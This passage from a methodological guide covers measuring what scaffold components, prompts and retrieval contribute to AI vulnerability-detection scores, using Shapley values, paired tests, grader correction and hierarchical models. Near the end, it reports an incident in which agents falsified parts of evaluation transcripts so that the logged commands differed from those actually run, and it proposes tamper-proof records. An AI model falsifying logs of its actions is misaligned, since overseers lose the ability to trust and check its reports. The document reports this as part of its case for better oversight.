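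Models can use very different numbers of tokens even in the same scaffold. In Terminus 2, Vals AI recorded an average of 3.71 million tokens per task for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 244,000 for Kimi K3, although their scores were within half a point of each other.

The budget should include everything the model reads and writes, in every copy of the model that the scaffold runs. Otherwise, a team of seven agents gets seven budgets. Runs with equal token budgets can still differ in cost, because models have different prices and providers may charge less for text the model has already read. A buyer may therefore prefer a limit in dollars.

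An evaluator can often use the logs of finished runs to compare them at a smaller budget. Seah and colleagues did this by counting a task as solved only if the agent had succeeded before reaching the smaller limit. Suppose scaffold A solves 20 of 50 tasks with up to 30 million tokens per task, and scaffold B solves 14 with up to 5 million. If A solved only 11 of its 20 within the first 5 million tokens spent on each task, B is better at that budget. This method can't show what B would do with 30 million. It may also be unfair to A, which might have worked differently if it had been told about the smaller limit.

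An agent that runs out of tokens might still have failed with more. Model E reached the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely improved its success rate. An evaluator who suspects that a limit is lowering one arm's success rate should raise it for every arm and check whether the gap between them changes.

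## Calculating and reporting what each component contributed

After running every arm on the same cases with the same budget, the evaluator must work out from the grid of scores what each component added. If the components interact, there is no single right answer. In LLM4Vuln, for example, retrieved knowledge helped GPT-4.1 on Solidity code under one prompt and hurt it under the other.

### Four scores and one interaction

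Sun and colleagues report these F1 scores for GPT-4.1. All four arms include extra context, and the knowledge is the summarised kind.

| | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Gain from chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved knowledge | 4.30 | 31.48 | +27.18 |
| Summarised knowledge | 14.85 | 16.90 | +2.05 |
| Gain from knowledge | +10.55 | −14.58 | |

A team that tested retrieval only with the plain prompt would report that it more than tripled the score. A team that started from the full system and removed retrieval would find that the score nearly doubled without it. The interaction measures this disagreement:

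interaction = F(K, P) − F(K) − F(P) + F(neither)

= 16.90 − 14.85 − 31.48 + 4.30 = −25.13

Here K is the summarised knowledge and P is the chain-of-thought prompt. The result is the change in score from adding knowledge with the prompt (−14.58) minus the change without it (+10.55). It also equals the actual score with both aids, 16.90, minus the 42.03 (4.30 + 10.55 + 27.18) that the system would score if the separate gains added up.

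GPT-4.1 flagged 96 of 153 vulnerable cases with the chain-of-thought prompt alone, but only 32 with the summaries added. Part of this drop may come from LLM4Vuln's changed instruction, which can narrow the question to one root cause, rather than from the knowledge in the summaries.

### Dividing the total gain

The system with both aids scores 12.60 points more than the system with neither. If the evaluator adds the prompt first, the prompt gets credit for 27.18 points and knowledge for −14.58. Adding knowledge first gives it 10.55 and the prompt 2.05. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over every possible order:

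- prompt: (27.18 + 2.05) / 2 = +14.6
- knowledge: (10.55 − 14.58) / 2 = −2.0

The two shares always add up to the total. For n components, the share of component i is a weighted sum over every set S of the other components:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

|S| is the number of components in S, and the weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly those components come before i. The calculation needs a score for every combination, so it requires a fully crossed design.

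The shares also depend on which components the evaluator counts. LLM4Vuln includes the same four arms without extra context, so context can be counted as a third component. With context counted, the baseline F1 is 6.98 and the total gain is 9.92, of which 8.8 is attributed to the prompt, 3.3 to context and −2.2 to knowledge. The prompt's share falls from 14.6 to 8.8, even though the scores are the same, because the prompt helped GPT-4.1 less when the model had no extra context.

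Retrieval's share of −2.0 makes it look almost harmless because it averages a large gain with the plain prompt and a larger loss with the chain-of-thought prompt. Someone already using the chain-of-thought prompt should therefore remove the summaries, while someone using the plain prompt has some reason to keep them. The method also divides the gain of the full system, which isn't the best of the four arms. Shapley values are reasonable for summarising many configurations, but a decision about one system should rest on the arms closest to it.

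The choice of measure matters as much as the method of division. The next table applies the same calculation to four measures. The last measure is the share of vulnerable code that GPT-4.1 flagged minus the share of safe code it flagged.

| Measure | Total change | Prompt's share | Knowledge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +12.6 | +14.6 | −2.0 |
| Precision | +25.2 | +12.2 | +13.0 |
| Recall | +7.8 | +15.7 | −7.8 |
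| Vulnerable minus safe code flagged | −5.2 | +0.7 | −5.9 |

Retrieval alone gave slightly higher precision than the chain-of-thought prompt alone, but the prompt led the model to find more than three times as many flaws. With summaries and the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 named the right flaw in 15 of 49 warnings, compared with 51 of 171 with the chain-of-thought prompt and no summaries. Precision was 4.76% with neither aid and about 30% in each of the other three arms. The last row shows a worse result with both aids than with neither. The model flagged vulnerable code 7.8 points more often than safe code with neither aid, but only 2.6 points more often with both.

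### How many cases the result rests on

Sun and colleagues state that they ran each case three times without retrieved knowledge. The counts are all multiples of three, which fits this only if the three runs gave identical results. That is conceivable for most of the models, which ran at temperature 0, the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible. But o4-mini doesn't support that setting, and its counts are also multiples of three. The simplest explanation is that the team counted one result three times.

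The sample is therefore 51 vulnerable functions, not 153. GPT-4.1 named the right flaw in 2 of them with the plain prompt and in 17 with the chain-of-thought prompt. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small counts than the textbook formula, gives intervals of 1% to 13% for the plain prompt and 22% to 47% for chain-of-thought. The difference is 29 percentage points, and Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives it an interval of 15 to 43 points. Treating the counts as 153 separate cases would narrow that interval to 21 to 37 points.

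A paired test uses the fact that both arms judged the same functions. Functions that both prompts got right, or both got wrong, don't help to decide which is better, so the test looks only at the disagreements. The published totals don't show whether the 2 functions are among the 17, but they leave only three possibilities:

| Found only with chain-of-thought | Found only with the plain prompt | Chance of a split this uneven if the prompts were equally good |
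|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 17 | 2 | 1 in 1,400 |

All three are strong evidence that the chain-of-thought prompt helped GPT-4.1 here. However, this is one of 108 comparisons between the two prompts in LLM4Vuln, and it stands out because the difference is large. Bonferroni's correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, would require odds of about 1 in 2,200, and the last row would miss that threshold. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that this correction can be too strict when comparisons share the same cases. The real uncertainty is also larger because the 51 functions come from only 11 projects, and functions from one project may be easy or hard for the same reasons.

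The effect of knowledge is less certain. The three answers per function in the arms with knowledge are worth somewhere between one and three independent cases:

effective sample = 153 / (1 + 2r)

The correlation r is 0 if a function's answers are unrelated and 1 if they always agree, so the effective sample is between 51 and 153. With the plain prompt, the summaries raised recall by 5.9 points, with a margin of roughly 7 to 10 points. With chain-of-thought, they lowered it by 21.6 points, with a margin of roughly 14 to 16. Only the loss is larger than its margin, so the data support it much better than the gain.

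### Errors made by the grader

These intervals assume the grader made no errors, but its error rate for Solidity flaw types was 19%. The grader accepted 2 of the 23 flagged functions under the plain prompt and 17 of 32 under chain-of-thought. At that error rate, about 4 of the 23 decisions and 6 of the 32 would be wrong. If every error favoured chain-of-thought, the true counts would be 6 for the plain prompt and 11 for chain-of-thought, a difference that chance could explain. It is unlikely that every error favoured chain-of-thought, but only a set of answers graded by people can rule that out.

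Arawjo recommends using those human grades to correct the score rather than only to reassure readers about the grader. The method is prediction-powered inference, and in its simplest form it is:

corrected score = grader's average on all cases + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the checked cases

If the model grader accepts 33% of all answers, but accepts 40% of a checked sample in which people accept 34%, subtracting the 6-point difference gives a corrected score of 27%. The interval has to include the uncertainty from the checked sample, so it widens when people have checked only a few answers. In Arawjo's simulations, tests run directly on model grades produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false findings was highest when the grader and the humans agreed almost perfectly, so the correction is needed even when agreement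 is high.

Arawjo's open-source software, *evalstats*, applies the correction and does not report statistics on fewer than 15 cases or 15 human grades. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, for tests with fewer than 100 cases. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a related framework for assessing the grader and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

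### Repeated runs and hierarchical models

Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. With n cases and k runs of each:

variance of the score = (variation between cases) / n + (variation between runs of a case) / (n × k)

Suppose a system solves about half of 50 cases, and results vary as much between cases as between runs of the same case. Running each case once gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and running each five times reduces it to 11. Using the same 250 attempts on 250 different cases would reduce it to 6. Repeats are more valuable when an evaluator compares two arms on the same cases, since much of the variation between cases cancels out. They also reveal unstable results, as when GPT-5.5 found different flaws in two runs on the production codebase. An average hides such differences, so the evaluator should also report how often the system solved each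 case.

Cyber tests often have several layers of this kind, with runs inside cases and cases inside projects. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present software from AISI that analyses all the layers together. For the GPT-4.1 example, a suitable model might be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bK + cP + dKP + case effect + project effect

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. K is 1 when the prompt includes the summaries and 0 otherwise, and P is coded the same way for chain-of-thought. d measures the interaction between K and P. Each case and project has its own effect, but the analysis assumes that effects of the same kind come from a common distribution. This pulls estimates based on little data towards the average. For example, if a project had two test functions and the model found both flaws, its estimated detection rate for that project would still be below 100%.

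According to Luettgau and colleagues, hierarchical models give stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, while ordinary t-tests need at least 20 to 30 per group. But the evaluator has to state assumptions about plausible values in advance and check that the calculation has worked. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the layers in the data produced biased estimates that could suggest false differences between language models. When estimating the effect of reasoning, a bootstrap that accounted for the layers was still four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model.

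A simpler option is to widen the error margins to account for related cases, as Miller has proposed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neither Miller's method nor HiBayES explicitly models the mix of tasks a system will face in use. Even a narrow interval from 51 Solidity functions can therefore be a poor predictor of performance on a company's own code.

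Readers also need to know which scale an evaluator used to measure an interaction. Suppose retrieval raises a score from 10% to 20% under one prompt and from 40% to 60% under another. The second gain is 10 points larger, but retrieval multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 in both cases, so the interaction would be zero in the hierarchical model above. GPT-4.1's interaction is strongly negative on both scales.

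### Dividing the variation between models and scaffolds

Evaluators who test several models in several scaffolds often ask how much of the variation in scores is explained by the choice of model and how much by the choice of scaffold. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined this question for science tasks using the Corral framework. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds across eight scientific fields, in more than 25,000 runs. They also gave each model separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each field required, and used the answers to help predict its success on the main tasks.

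Measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the type and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model largely determines performance and that better scaffolds alone can't repair poor reasoning. But their two scaffolds differed mainly in whether the model expressed its actions as text or through a structured interface. Both had the same tools, and Corral counts tools as part of the task. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about scaffolds that add a decompiler, a memory system or a fuzzer.

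Zhang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

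Zhang and colleagues found that the variance between scaffolds was, on average, 7.8 times the variance between models. They had chosen models with almost equal scores on a public leaderboard and made the scaffolds deliberately different, whereas Corral compared quite different models in similar scaffolds. Each result applies only to the models and scaffolds tested, so neither shows whether the model or the scaffold matters more in general.

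### Whether a new scaffold reverses the ranking

A different model leads in each column of that table. Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of models across every pair of scaffolds and found that the order reversed in 6 of 9 comparisons. Six is the most that three models and three scaffolds can produce, but it would occur 47% of the time if each scaffold ranked the models at random. Some of the reversals also depend on a gap of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. The full scaffold clearly helped all three models, by 8.5 to 13 points, but the grid doesn't show that any model is better than another in a particular scaffold.

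Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide stronger evidence from 22 benchmarks and 30,859 attempts. They estimate reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would hold up in a similar evaluation with new tasks or scaffolds. Rankings of complete systems scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84. Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking shows why more tasks may not help:

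reliability = M / (M + A/t + B/s + E/(t × s))

M is the lasting variation between models, A is the variation from models suiting particular tasks, B is the variation from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is everything else; t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks does not reduce B/s. If M and B are equal, the reliability of a test with two scaffolds cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks it has, while four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.80. Hardy and colleagues found that unlimited extra tasks would have improved the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. In the main part of their data, each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so their estimates of B are uncertain. The nine benchmarks in that part cover tasks such as web browsing, programming and customer service, but not vulnerability detection.

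### Proposals for disclosing scaffolds

Readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable unless evaluators describe the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, checking of outputs, and permissions. They also want evaluators to test at least two models in at least two scaffolds, then report how much scores vary with the model and with the scaffold, and how many rankings reverse. This test can begin to show what a component contributed, which the card alone can't do.

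*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the scaffold into eight parts and gives standing instructions their own entry. If the alias2-mini comparison had used this format, readers would have seen that one scaffold gave the model pages of security advice. The proposal also distinguishes a product release from an individual run, because agents can now edit their own tools and settings. For each run, the evaluator would record the starting configuration, every important change, and the final state.

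Gertler and colleagues want software to write these records somewhere the agent can't alter them. They cite an investigation of an OpenAI evaluation incident in July 2026, in which agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, so that the recorded commands differed from those run. Companies may resist disclosing scaffolds they consider trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues suggest that companies publish a description and keep the details available for authorised checks. They expect leaderboards and large buyers to have the most power to demand this.

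One example in their case for disclosure needs the same caution as the ranking reversals. In a 50-task test of mobile software development, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 6 tasks (12%) with one scaffold and 1 task (2%) with another, a gap that chance could explain.

### What to publish

Neither proposal was written for vulnerability tests, where readers also need to know about retrieved reports, safe twins and grading. A report on such a test should include:

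1. The quantity measured (the bare model, one component's gain, or the ceiling) and the effort put into elicitation.
2. The exact model version, effort setting, temperature, provider and test dates.
3. The scaffold, including its tools, standing instructions, network access, retries and stopping rule.
4. The full prompts, the source and dates of the knowledge store, and the rule for choosing extra code.
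5. The number of independent cases and projects, publication dates relative to each model's training cutoff, and the source of the safe cases.
6. Results for every arm, including those in which a component made things worse.
7. Raw counts of right types, wrong types, misses, false alarms and correctly cleared code.
8. The result for each case and run, so that others can do paired tests.
9. Differences between arms with intervals, and the number of comparisons made.
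10. The grader's errors in each direction, as judged by people who didn't know which arm produced an answer.
11. Tokens and cost per arm, and the findings of any check for leaks or cheating.

If space is short, items 7 and 8 are the most valuable, because other researchers can use them to recalculate almost everything else. According to a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

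The headline claim should also state the conditions under which it holds. In their introduction, Sun and colleagues write that retrieved knowledge substantially improves conventional models' performance on Solidity, "with F1 scores nearly doubling on average". This is true only with the plain prompt. Their results support a longer statement:

Summaries of past reports raised the mean F1 of GPT-4.1, Phi-3 and Llama-3 from 9 to 17 on 51 vulnerable and 51 safe Solidity functions, with extra context and a plain prompt. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the mean rose only from 19 to 21, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 31 to 17. Under the plain prompt, Phi-3 and Llama-3 flagged nearly all the safe functions with or without the summaries, so their gains don't show that they recognised vulnerable code any better.

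A buyer who uses GPT-4.1 with a chain-of-thought prompt might pay for a retrieval system after reading the original sentence, but probably not after reading this one.
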